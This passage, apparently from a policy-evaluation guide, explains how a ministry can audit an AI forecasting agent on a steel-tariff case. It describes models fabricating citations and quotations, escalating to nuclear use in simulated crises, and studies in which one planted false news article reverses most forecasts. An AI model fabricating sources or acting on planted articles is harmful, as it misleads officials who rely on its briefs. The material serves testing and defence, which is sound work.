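| The partner's steelmakers go on losing money | Yes | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The exchange rate stays about the same | Yes | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In a reverse-and-rerun test, the reviewer replaces one assumption with a specific alternative, such as "a trade agreement exempts our exports from the duty", and tells the agent to treat it as established. The reviewer keeps everything else the same, including the saved pages the agent reads, and starts each run in a new session. Before any runs, the reviewer writes down which way the recommendation should move. The test also needs a reworded request with the same meaning, to show how much the answer varies when no assumption has changed.

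**Record what moved.** The agent answers each version ten times:

| Change to the request | Expected effect on the recommendation | Runs that recommend starting in January |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 of 10 |
| Reworded, same meaning | None | 8 of 10 |
| Our exports are exempt | Much weaker | 1 of 10 |
| Other countries raise their duties too | Much weaker | 9 of 10 |
| The partner decides a year later | Weaker | 5 of 10 |
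| The steelmakers return to profit | Weaker | 3 of 10 |
| The exchange rate falls by 10% | None | 8 of 10 |

With ten runs per version, a fall from 9 to 3 or fewer is unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall to 5 could be, so the result for a later decision needs more runs.

The most useful finding is that the recommendation depends on an assumption about the exemption that the brief never mentions and little supports, so the ministry should consult its trade lawyers before it spends money. The audit also found that the agent recommends a scheme to find buyers in other countries even if those countries close their markets, when the scheme makes little sense. Someone who has thought about those markets should rewrite that part of the brief.

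Assumptions can also matter in combination. The scheme might survive either a delay or a return to profit but not both, so the reviewer should reverse the two or three most important assumptions together as well as one at a time.

### A conclusion that never moves, and one that moves with the wording

If the agent gives the same recommendation whichever assumption is reversed, the policy may be a good one in all these futures, or the agent may have settled on an answer first and fitted reasons to it. A reviewer can tell which by making a reversal that must change the answer, such as telling the agent that the trading partner has signed a treaty abolishing all steel duties. If the agent still recommends preparing for a higher duty, its stated reasons have little to do with its conclusion.

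Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar pattern when language models voted on real Swiss referenda. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A brief from such a model could give specific reasons against any reform, and a reader who saw only that brief could not tell that the model rejects most proposals.

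The opposite failure is a recommendation that changes when only the wording does. In Barmettler's test, consistency across languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4. A difference in wording between two answers matters only if officials would act differently on them. *Assessment Method for Generative AI Technology in Foresight and Policy Design* gives the example of a chatbot that described itself with the phrase "vast array" in one answer and the word "diverse" in another.

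If rewording had cut the ministry's 9 runs to 3, the falls after the reversals would have meant little, because an irrelevant change would have had the same effect. The ministry could then have used the agent's scenarios to start a discussion, but it would have needed to disregard the recommendation.

### Political lean, pro-AI lean and the user's framing

Some assumptions come from the model rather than the evidence, so they may appear in every brief. Political lean is the best-studied example. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested in the economically left and socially libertarian part of the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political attitudes. But *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) warns that many such studies use poor methods, especially those that give models multiple-choice questionnaires.

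A questionnaire score is a poor guide to how an agent will write about a steel duty. Barmettler found that 66 models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions were closest to those of politicians on the left, with agreement falling steadily towards the right, but that models' answers on the referenda were closest to the positions of centrist parties.

Asking the model about its own politics doesn't help either. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models described their default position as centrist, but their answers to individual questions placed them on the libertarian left. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which people saw a leftward slant in answers about American politics. Readers may notice a slant that obvious, but an assumption about how a government responds to its steelworkers is easier to miss.

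A reviewer can test directly for political bias by giving the agent two versions of the steel case that differ only in whether a left-wing or a right-wing government is considering the duty. If the forecast or the tone changes, the reviewer should ask whether past cases justify the difference. The reviewer should repeat the test in every language that officials use. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five ways of prompting nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language shifted the models' stance the most.

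Models also favour AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This alone does not prove a bias, because AI may be a good recommendation.

Trabelsi and colleagues therefore also asked the models to estimate salaries. They swapped only the job titles in 495 pairs of closely matched jobs, keeping the occupation, location, industry and year the same. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, but the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models ran without web search, so an agent that looks up salaries might do better. A ministry can copy the design by replacing "an AI system for customs checks" in a brief with "a larger team of customs inspectors",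 keeping the stated cost and accuracy the same, and checking whether the agent's assessment becomes less favourable.

An agent may also adopt the view it detects in the request. The evidence on political questions is mixed. *POW* (2025) cites a study in which a model's political leaning changed with demographic details in the prompt, while *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias* cites one in which models often leaned left even when the prompt evoked conservative views. The ministry can test its agent by adding "The minister favours this scheme" to the request in some runs and "The minister doubts this scheme" in others. If the agent recommends the scheme in 9 of 10 runs with the first sentence and 3 of 10 with the second, the brief partly repeats the minister's opinion. Staff should then leave such opinions out of requests, including hints such as "explain why we should act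 now".

### Methods of challenge

An assumption audit tests a finished brief. Structured challenge requires people to argue against the brief using a set method, so objections don't depend on someone being brave enough to raise them. Several of these methods come from intelligence analysis.

| Method | What the group does | For the steel brief |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | Lists what must be true, and asks why anyone believes it and what would make it false | Finds that nobody has confirmed whether our exports would be exempt |
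| Premortem | Imagines that the plan has failed, and each person writes down why before any discussion | "The new buyers wanted a grade of steel that our mills don't make" |
| Devil's advocate | Gives one person the job of building the best case against the conclusion | Argues that the partner is threatening a duty only to win concessions on farm goods |
| Competing hypotheses | Compares every piece of evidence with every explanation | Compares "will raise the duty" with "is bluffing" |

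Analysing competing hypotheses takes the most work. The group lists explanations across the top of a grid and evidence down the side, then marks where each piece of evidence conflicts with an explanation. A minister's angry speech fits both a real plan to raise the duty and a bluff, so it doesn't help the group choose between them. A budget for extra customs officers fits a bluff much less well. The group provisionally prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, which guards against collecting facts that support a favourite explanation but would fit its rivals equally well.

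The AI Futures Project proposes another method for testing a policy proposal, called scenario scrutiny. Someone writes a concrete story in which the proposal succeeds, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether each actor has already done whatever serves it best. If nobody can write a plausible story, the proposal is unlikely to work. The group used this method on its own proposal for the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, and realised that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist. It then added an earlier programme to develop that technology.

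For the steel scheme, the story might begin with exporters sending their steel to three new countries. Steelmakers there lose sales and ask for protection, and their governments raise duties too. Following the incentives of people the brief never mentioned thus leads back to the assumption about open markets, which ranked second in the audit.

One reader of the proposal objected that leaders do not always follow their country's interests, and gave tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project accepts such departures if the writer gives a reason for them. A reviewer should therefore accept a scenario in which the partner's leader harms his own carmakers if the leader's record supports it. The group also warns that writing a scenario can make people too confident in it. It considers a good story a minimum requirement for a policy, which is not enough to justify adopting that policy.

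### Who should run the challenge

People who know the steel trade can best judge which objections matter, but they may share their office's assumptions, so at least one challenger should come from outside the team that asked for the brief. Using these methods doesn't guarantee a better decision, and a controlled trial is needed to show that they improve decisions.

The model that wrote the brief can produce dozens of objections to it in a minute. Auditors should use a new session, without the earlier conversation, and ask the model for the best case against the brief rather than whether the brief is sound. The main weakness of this check is that a model that left out a consideration while writing may leave it out again while reviewing.

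A different model, preferably from another company, may catch some of these omissions, but it will catch fewer if the two models tend to miss the same things. If each model overlooks an important assumption 30% of the time, both would overlook it 9% of the time if their errors were independent, and 30% of the time if they always erred together. There is some reason to expect overlap, since all nine models in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* leaned the same way on 8 of the 24 issues, and the Hivemind studies found similarities between models from different companies. These studies measured similar answers rather than shared mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate where between 9% and 30% the figure would fall.

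Two officials should write their own lists of assumptions before they see any list from a model, because a long and fluent list can make them stop looking for others. One model can then add objections, and a second model can add more. Someone who knows the field then decides which objections to test by reversal and records the reasons for dismissing the rest.

### When models play governments or populations

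The ministry could let models act out a scenario instead of asking them for one, with one model playing its own government and another the trading partner. Most published work of this kind concerns war. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024, both of which used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not portray meaningful differences between opponents.

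In Payne's own study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program randomly replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

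| Share of a model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. In 95% of games both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts and demonstrations, but this figure does not measure the use of weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

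Deadlines seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The highest level to which it typically escalated also rose, from nuclear signalling to threats of a strategic strike. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. A ministry that simulates a dispute should therefore run it both with and without a deadline, keeping everything else the same.

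The rules of the game may explain some of the aggression. Every game ended with a winner. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, describing one of them as unpredictable, so some of a model's apparent character may come from the role it was playing. A model in a game also has no life or family to fear for, as a real leader does.

**Checking against real behaviour.** Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. This is very hard for nuclear crises, because there have been few and none has ended in a nuclear exchange. Researchers could compare the results with those of experienced officials playing the same game, although officials in a game may also behave differently from leaders in a real crisis.

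Trade disputes offer more data. Suppose the ministry collects 40 past cases in which one country raised a steel duty, and the other side retaliated in 12 of them (30%). If simulated governments retaliate in 28 of the 40 (70%), the simulation exaggerates conflict. Even if the simulation matches the 30%, its governments might retaliate in the wrong cases, so the ministry should also check whether retaliation becomes more likely under the same conditions as in the record, such as when the retaliating country has an election soon. To limit leakage from the models' training data, the ministry should use mainly obscure or recent cases and disguise the names.

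Simulated populations need the same kind of check. Barnett and colleagues cite 2023 work by Park and colleagues, who filled a game world resembling *The Sims* with characters run by language models. The characters behaved believably, but real people might behave differently.

Suppose the ministry has a model answer as 1,000 different steel exporters, and 62% of the answers are in favour of joining the scheme. The usual formula gives a margin of error of three percentage points, but it applies only to a random sample of real exporters. The model can make the same mistake in every role, and adding more roles would not reduce that error. If a survey of 100 real exporters finds that 45% would join, the survey is the better guide, even though its margin of error is about ten points.

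The ministry should compare the spread of answers as well as the average. If almost every simulated small exporter gives the same reason for refusing while real ones give a dozen, the simulation lacks the variety officials need to design the scheme. A simulation that fails these comparisons can still suggest a reaction nobody had considered, and officials can then ask real exporters about it.

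## Testing the agent against false and planted information

An assumption audit takes the facts in a brief as given, but some of them may be wrong. The agent may have misread a source, relied on an old one, or found a false report that somebody had published. The ministry should begin with ordinary errors, which a reviewer can find by tracing claims to their sources.

### Tracing a claim to its source

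For each claim, the reviewer asks four questions:

| Question | What the reviewer does | An error in the steel brief |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Opens the link and, if it fails, looks for an archived copy | The link is dead and no archive has a copy |
| Does it say this? | Finds the exact passage | The 15% on the page is the duty on aluminium |
| Is it current? | Looks for a later version, correction or withdrawal | The duty was 10% in March but rose in June |
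| Are several reports copies of one? | Finds out who first gathered the fact | Four newspapers reprinted one agency story |

A dead link does not prove that an agent invented the source, because a real page may have since disappeared. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open. Some of these had copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, which showed that the pages had once existed. The rest, 3% to 13% of all the cited addresses, had no archived copy and had probably never existed.

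The archive lacks some real pages, so a missing copy is a strong warning but not proof. Some websites also block automated visitors, so a person should try a link before counting it as dead. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that ran these checks, the share of links in the final answers that were confirmed dead fell below 1%. A supplier can therefore prevent most of these errors.

A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

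The share of supported claims fell with more searching, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The test may have been too strict, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that may have had nothing to do with the source.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by nine research agents, warns that a number an agent reports can appear in a source without having come from it. A reviewer who finds "15%" on a page therefore still has to read the sentence around it. The study also warns against treating a claim as false because nobody could verify it, so the reviewer should record "contradicted" and "could not check" separately.

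Errors can also enter after the agent has read the source correctly. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the sentences tested, while an agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 85% of the errors in final reports arose when the lead agent put the report together. About a third of those were claims that its notes did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. These figures are approximate, because the automated check matched human judgements on only 76% of 50 sentences. The ministry should ask the supplier to save the agents' notes, so that a reviewer can see where an error began.

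*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a useful rule for telling copies from independent reports by tracing where the evidence came from, regardless of how many outlets carried it. Two reports are independent if they rest on separate interviews, measurements or datasets, but not if both repeat the same press release.

Copying is common among news outlets. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the archive and the detector missed every test article that a language model had reworded.

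The researchers also showed models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after reading one report and 90% after reading three identical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and fell to zero when the researchers added a note that the three reports had a single source. Such results depend on the model and the setting, as *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) notes, so the ministry should test its own agent. It could give the agent one genuine article about the steel dispute, then the same article from three outlets. If the average forecast over five runs rises from 18% to 27%, the agent is probably counting copies as new evidence.

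A supplier's citation score is unlikely to cover all four questions. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

### How many citations to check

If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen citations and finds no errors, the agent's error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. An agent with error rate r has this chance of passing:

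(1 − r)^60

The chance is 5% when r is 4.9%, so an agent with a higher error rate would pass less than one time in twenty. The upper limit rises to 7.7% if the reviewer finds one error and to 12.4% if the reviewer finds three. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 citations without an error.

The sample should come from many briefs, because one misreading can produce several errors in the same brief. Few agents are likely to pass, since about 14 of the 60 citations would lack support at the rate Onweller and colleagues measured for their best model.

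A random sample measures the overall error rate, but it can easily miss the claim that matters most. Even with a 5% error rate, a brief with 40 citations contains two errors on average. The reviewer should therefore also check every claim that would change the recommendation if it were wrong. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to comparing research reports, checking outside sources only for claims that could affect the judgement.

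### What one false article can do

Tracing a citation does not help if the source itself is false. Forecasting agents search the open web, where anyone can publish. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured how far one fabricated news article could move the agents' forecasts. They used 183 questions about share prices, 308 prediction-market questions and five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

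The researchers first placed the fabricated article among the pages that a model read. It reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way. Random variation explains only a small part of this, since 17% of the share-price forecasts reversed when the researchers repeated them without the article. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of share-price decisions and 17% of prediction-market decisions, compared with 64% and 52% for the fabricated one.

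They then tested whether agents would find the fabricated article on their own. They used published descriptions to rebuild two deployed systems, the Bridgewater agent (which Stadie had helped to design) and one from xAI. Each rebuilt agent searched a closed news archive that contained the article.

| | Share prices | Sport | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater design: found the article | 88% | 88% | 98% | 89% |
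| Bridgewater design: opposing forecasts reversed | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| xAI design: found the article | 90% | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| xAI design: opposing forecasts reversed | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| Single search: found the article | 17% | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| Single search: opposing forecasts reversed | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |

The two deployed designs found the article in about 90% of runs because several agents search in different ways. This helps them find real news but also exposes them to false news. The effect was largest on politics, the category closest to the ministry's questions.

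Reversal rates mean little without a comparison run. On share prices, the single-search forecaster reversed as often as the Bridgewater design, although it found the article in only 17% of runs. Most of its reversals came from ordinary variation between runs.

The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages each, so agents might find a false article less often on the live web. The effect was also weaker for forecasts further ahead. In a separate test, showing the article to single-search forecasters reversed 72% of opposing forecasts 7 days ahead and 54% of those 30 days ahead. Nobody has shown how large the effect would be on a year-ahead tariff question.

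**A forecast's explanation gives little warning that its evidence is fabricated.** When the researchers asked four of the models whether passages were fabricated, they flagged 98% of the fabricated ones but also 46% of the genuine ones. Without being asked, the models rarely expressed doubt. In single-search forecasts, 95% of the explanations relied on the invented event and 6% questioned it. The Bridgewater design's supervisor model noted weak sourcing in 29% of runs, but it can replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

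When Zhang and Stadie gave the models two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions, 83% of the explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction.

**Why average accuracy missed the harm.** The researchers compared the share-price forecasts with what the market did:

| | Correct without the article | Correct with the article |
|---|---|---|
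| All 183 questions | 48% | 52% |
| 87 questions where the article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| 96 questions where it pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |

The gains and losses almost cancelled out, so a tester who looked only at average accuracy would have seen no harm. But the forecasts were now correct mainly when the author of the false article had guessed correctly. The gains and losses cancelled partly because the original forecasts were about as accurate as coin tosses and the false articles supported the correct outcome about half the time. On questions that an agent usually gets right, false articles would be more likely to lower its average accuracy.

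### Separating the false claim from the extra reading

An extra article can move a forecast even if it favours neither outcome. Lu and Zhang (2026) measured this effect in *The Corroboration Illusion*, using 500 resolved ForecastBench questions and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Their three forecasters used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One false article moved 56% of opposing forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 12% when the run was repeated without it.

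As a control, Lu and Zhang gave the forecasters five balanced articles on the same topic. With one forecaster, these articles raised 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Five false articles arguing for "yes" did this to 74%, so the false content accounts for about 44 percentage points. They ran this control only with five articles, so part of the 56% moved by a single false article may come from having more to read.

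The forecasters were weak even without false articles. The best of the three had a Brier score of 0.184, worse than the 0.127 it would have received by always forecasting the base rate of 15%. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to a stronger agent, though Zhang and Stadie's results show that newer models are vulnerable too.

The best-scoring forecaster was also the easiest to mislead. It used the same model as another forecaster in the study, but its instructions stressed base rates and it kept at most five highly relevant articles, while the other kept up to ten. Without false articles, its Brier score was 0.184, compared with 0.250 for the other forecaster (lower is better). Five false articles arguing for "yes" moved its forecasts by an average of 22 percentage points and the other's by 18, after subtracting the effect of the neutral articles.

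The stricter filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the false ones, because the false articles were closely on topic. On average, 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the looser filter. The two forecasters also had different instructions, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. The more vulnerable forecaster had the better Brier score, so a ministry that chose by that score alone would have picked it.

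A false claim's effect on the score depends on which answer it supports. Articles supporting "yes" worsened the better forecaster's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.432. Articles supporting "no" slightly improved it, to 0.177, because 85% of the questions resolved as "no". The ministry should therefore measure how far the forecasts move, whether or not the score changes.

### Running a trial safely

Both research teams worked with closed archives and put nothing false on the web. The ministry should do the same, and test a copy of the agent that has no access to the internet or the live horizon scan. A named person should control the false material and make sure no forecast from the trial reaches a real brief. The ministry can use retracted news reports for some of the material instead of inventing it all. These reports should be recent enough that the model did not learn of their retraction in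 training.

Each question needs four versions: the saved pages alone, the same pages again, the pages with one added genuine article, and the pages with one added false article. The genuine article should be on the same topic, about as long, and in the same position as the false one. The tester should average five runs of each version. Suppose the ministry does this for 40 trade questions and compares each version with the first:

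| Version | Average movement towards the false claim | Forecasts that crossed the ministry's 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same pages again | 0 points | 2 of 40 |
| One genuine article added | 3 points | 5 of 40 |
| One false article added | 16 points | 21 of 40 |

The false claim moved the average forecast 13 points further than a genuine article did, and 16 more forecasts crossed the threshold at which the ministry would start preparing exporters. Both measures are useful because a move from 15% to 22% would change that decision, while a much larger one from 60% to 76% would not. The analysis plan should set the largest acceptable movement before the trial begins.

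The first test shows what happens once the agent has read the false article. To measure how often the agent finds the article, the tester should then add it to the archive and let the agent search for itself.

Some movement is reasonable. Suppose the agent's forecast is 14%, and a false article reports that the partner's cabinet has approved the duty. If the report were true, the right forecast might be 90%. An agent that gave the report an even chance of being true should forecast:

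0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 14% = 52%

For the trial to be fair, the agent therefore needs a way to check the claim. The archive could include the partner's official gazette and cabinet announcements for that week, none of which mention the decision. A careful agent would check these and keep its estimate close to 14%. The tester should record whether the agent looked for confirmation and whether it warned in its brief that the claim came from a single source.

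The ministry can also test a real forecast without false material, by removing one source at a time and rerunning the agent. If the forecast drops from 41% to 15% without one article, an official should confirm that article's claim independently before anyone acts on the forecast. The ministry has to remove all copies of an article together, because any that remain may hide its influence.

### What protection costs

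Published defences against false articles are incomplete, and they also affect forecasts when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. Zhang and Stadie tested two defences together on questions with no false article. The defences changed 29% of the decisions, whereas rerunning the unprotected system changed 9%. The defences also discarded 39% of the genuine news passages they examined and needed 48 model calls per forecast, compared with one for the simplest forecaster.

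The defences could discard a passage the ministry needs, such as the gazette notice that announces a steel investigation. The researchers did not find that the defences made forecasts less accurate, but their test could not have detected a difference of a few percentage points. If the supplier offers such protection, the ministry should switch it on and repeat the accuracy test on its own 200 questions, because the earlier Brier score of 0.194 was measured without it.

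## Whether checks catch errors before decisions are made

Finding an error in the agent's brief doesn't help the ministry unless somebody then corrects it. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a lawyer who wrote an American court brief with the chatbot Claude. A law clerk caught invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Seven other quotations from earlier rulings in the filed brief did not appear in those rulings or misrepresented them. In May 2026, the judge fined the lawyer but still granted part of his motion.

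The case helps to separate four claims that "the check works" could mean:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What happened in the lawyer's case |
|---|---|---|
| The check finds errors | Reviewers find a large share of known errors | The clerk found some invented quotations |
| Somebody acts on the finding | The author changes the text in response | The lawyer asked Claude for corrections |
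| The output improves | The final version is more accurate than the draft | The filed brief still had seven bad quotations |
| The decision improves | People decide better with the check than without it | Nobody knows, and the judge granted part of the motion anyway |

Most trials of people working with AI forecasts measure the accuracy of the output. Few studies measure decisions, and evidence about accuracy does not establish an effect on decisions.

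### People forecasting with an AI assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six numerical questions about the end of that year, such as how many commercial flights would be operating worldwide (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They randomly gave each person one of three assistants: GPT-4 Turbo told to follow the principles of superforecasting, the same model told to be overconfident and ignore base rates, or, for the comparison group, an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts.

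| | Good assistant | Deliberately poor assistant | Weak model, no forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Improvement on the weak model | 24% | 28% | – |
| Average error without the Bitcoin question | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Improvement on the weak model | 41% | 29% | – |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the comparison group's errors. The often-quoted gain of 24% to 28% includes results from the poor assistant, which did slightly better than the good one, although the difference could be due to chance. The good assistant did better only when the researchers dropped a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power. That result is weaker evidence because they decided to drop the question after seeing the results.

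Bad advice probably helped because few people know even roughly how many flights are in operation or how much computing power Bitcoin uses. A biased figure of about the right size is better than a guess that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. The benefit varied between questions. When the researchers directly asked the poor assistant how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, its answer was 471% too high. People who used it had an average error of 0.68 on that question, against 0.71 for the comparison group and 0.34 for people who used the good assistant. On the dollar-rouble exchange rate, users of the poor assistant did worse than the comparison group (0.78 against 0.67).

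The trial had no group that worked without a model. It also excluded people who never used their assistant, so the result applies only to those who did. It shows that an assistant can improve the output of people who know little about the subject, but not that they noticed bad advice. It is also weak evidence about trade specialists using a modern agent that searches the web.

Newer studies are smaller or less direct. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams working alone with 14 teams that could use one of four language models. It attributes the accuracy of the teams with a model to people's own abilities rather than to the model's benchmark results. But only three or four teams used each model, too few to rule out real differences between models.

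The same study sorted people by how they used the model. Some adopted its answer with little thought, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others went back and forth with it. These habits were strongly related to ability, so the study can't show that officials would forecast better if the ministry told them to guess first.

Another approach is to have a person and an AI answer independently, then have a second person decide if they disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applied this rule to past forecasts, including 21,302 by 500 people on 422 ForecastBench cases. None of the forecasters had seen the AI's answer, so they could not have over-relied on it.

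Suppose each person is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 63.75% of cases and disagree in 32.5%. The second person settles three-quarters of the disagreements correctly:

0.6375 + 0.325 × 0.75 = 0.88

The rule is right 88% of the time, more often than either the first person or the AI alone. But the second person never sees the cases where the first person and the AI make the same error. If both are wrong in 10% of cases instead of 3.75%, the rule is right only 85% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

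The rule also requires yes/no answers, and the ministry should use its own threshold to separate "yes" from "no". At the ministry's 20% threshold, an official who puts the chance of a steel tariff at 14% would answer "no", and an agent that puts it at 22% would answer "yes". Both would answer "no" if the question were whether the tariff is more likely than not, so their disagreement would be missed.

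Adding a person does not always help. Schoenegger and colleagues cite medical research in which access to AI did not improve diagnoses. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment in retail in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast horizon was short.

### When the advice is wrong

The most useful experiments for the ministry measure how many people follow an AI when it makes a mistake. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Of the consultants who used GPT-4, 60% to 70% still reached the correct answer, compared with about 84% of those who worked without it.

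Reviewers face a similar problem when an AI helps them check another AI's work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking. An AI rater judged 87.7% of items correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. Sending every claim to a human reviewer would therefore have produced more mistakes than leaving them all to the AI.

People did better than the AI on the items where it was least confident. They were right on 71.3% of those items, and the AI on 60.5%. These figures set a lower limit on the share of the AI's errors that people would have caught. Even if people were right on every item the AI got right, they must also have been right on another 10.8% of the items. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the items, so people were right on at least 27% of the items it got wrong.

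The researchers used the AI's rating where the AI was confident and people's ratings elsewhere. This was significantly more accurate than using the AI alone, though the gain is small when few items go to people. If a tenth of them do, accuracy rises by about one percentage point (0.1 × 10.8). The method worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the hard items. The ministry would have to confirm that both conditions hold for its own trade claims.

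The information an AI shows reviewers also affects how much they rely on it. People relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust matched its accuracy more closely when it showed only search results and evidence. A ministry that uses an AI critic should therefore show reviewers the evidence the critic found and withhold its verdict until they have recorded their own.

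These results concern individual claims that the reviewer was given. They are evidence that an AI critic can find factual errors, but not that it would notice an unstated assumption, such as the one about exemptions in the steel brief.

### Structured methods of analysis

Intelligence agencies have taught methods such as competing hypotheses and devil's advocacy for decades, but Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found little evidence on whether these methods work. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use competing hypotheses or their usual approach on a task with a known correct answer. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent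 and accurate. Analysts using the method were also less likely to take base rates into account.

An example shows why base rates are a weak point. Suppose 15% of the partner's past steel investigations led to a higher duty. A group now has three pieces of evidence. Two are twice as likely if the partner will raise the duty as if it is bluffing, and one is twice as likely if it is bluffing. By counting conflicts, the group finds two against "bluffing" and one against "will raise the duty", so it prefers the second explanation. The correct calculation starts from the base rate:

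- Odds of a higher duty before the evidence: 0.15/0.85 = 0.176
- Odds after the evidence: 0.176 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 0.353
- Probability: 0.353/1.353 = 26%

A rise in the duty is still unlikely, although fewer pieces of evidence conflict with it. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs from the correct calculation when some explanations start out much more likely than others, as in their experiment. A problem whose explanations started out about equally likely would have been a fairer test.

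Whitesmith found in 2019 that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Critics add that rating pieces of evidence separately encourages analysts to overlook connections between them, such as two reports that share a source. The ministry can still use the grid to lay out its reasoning, but it should not count filling it in as evidence that the conclusion is sound.

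Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in forecasting improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over a series of tournaments. This is evidence that training improves forecasts, but it does not show that trained officials are better at finding errors in an agent's brief, which is a different skill. Karvetski and colleagues found in 2013 that statistically adjusting people's probability estimates to obey the rules of probability also made them more accurate.

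Much less evidence is available for premortems and devil's advocacy. People who use them may well raise more objections, but most of those objections could be unimportant. To test either method, the ministry could give one group of reviewers an hour to apply it to a brief with known errors and another group an hour to read the same brief in the usual way. Both groups need the same amount of time because any improvement could otherwise come from the extra time.

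### What happened in real cases

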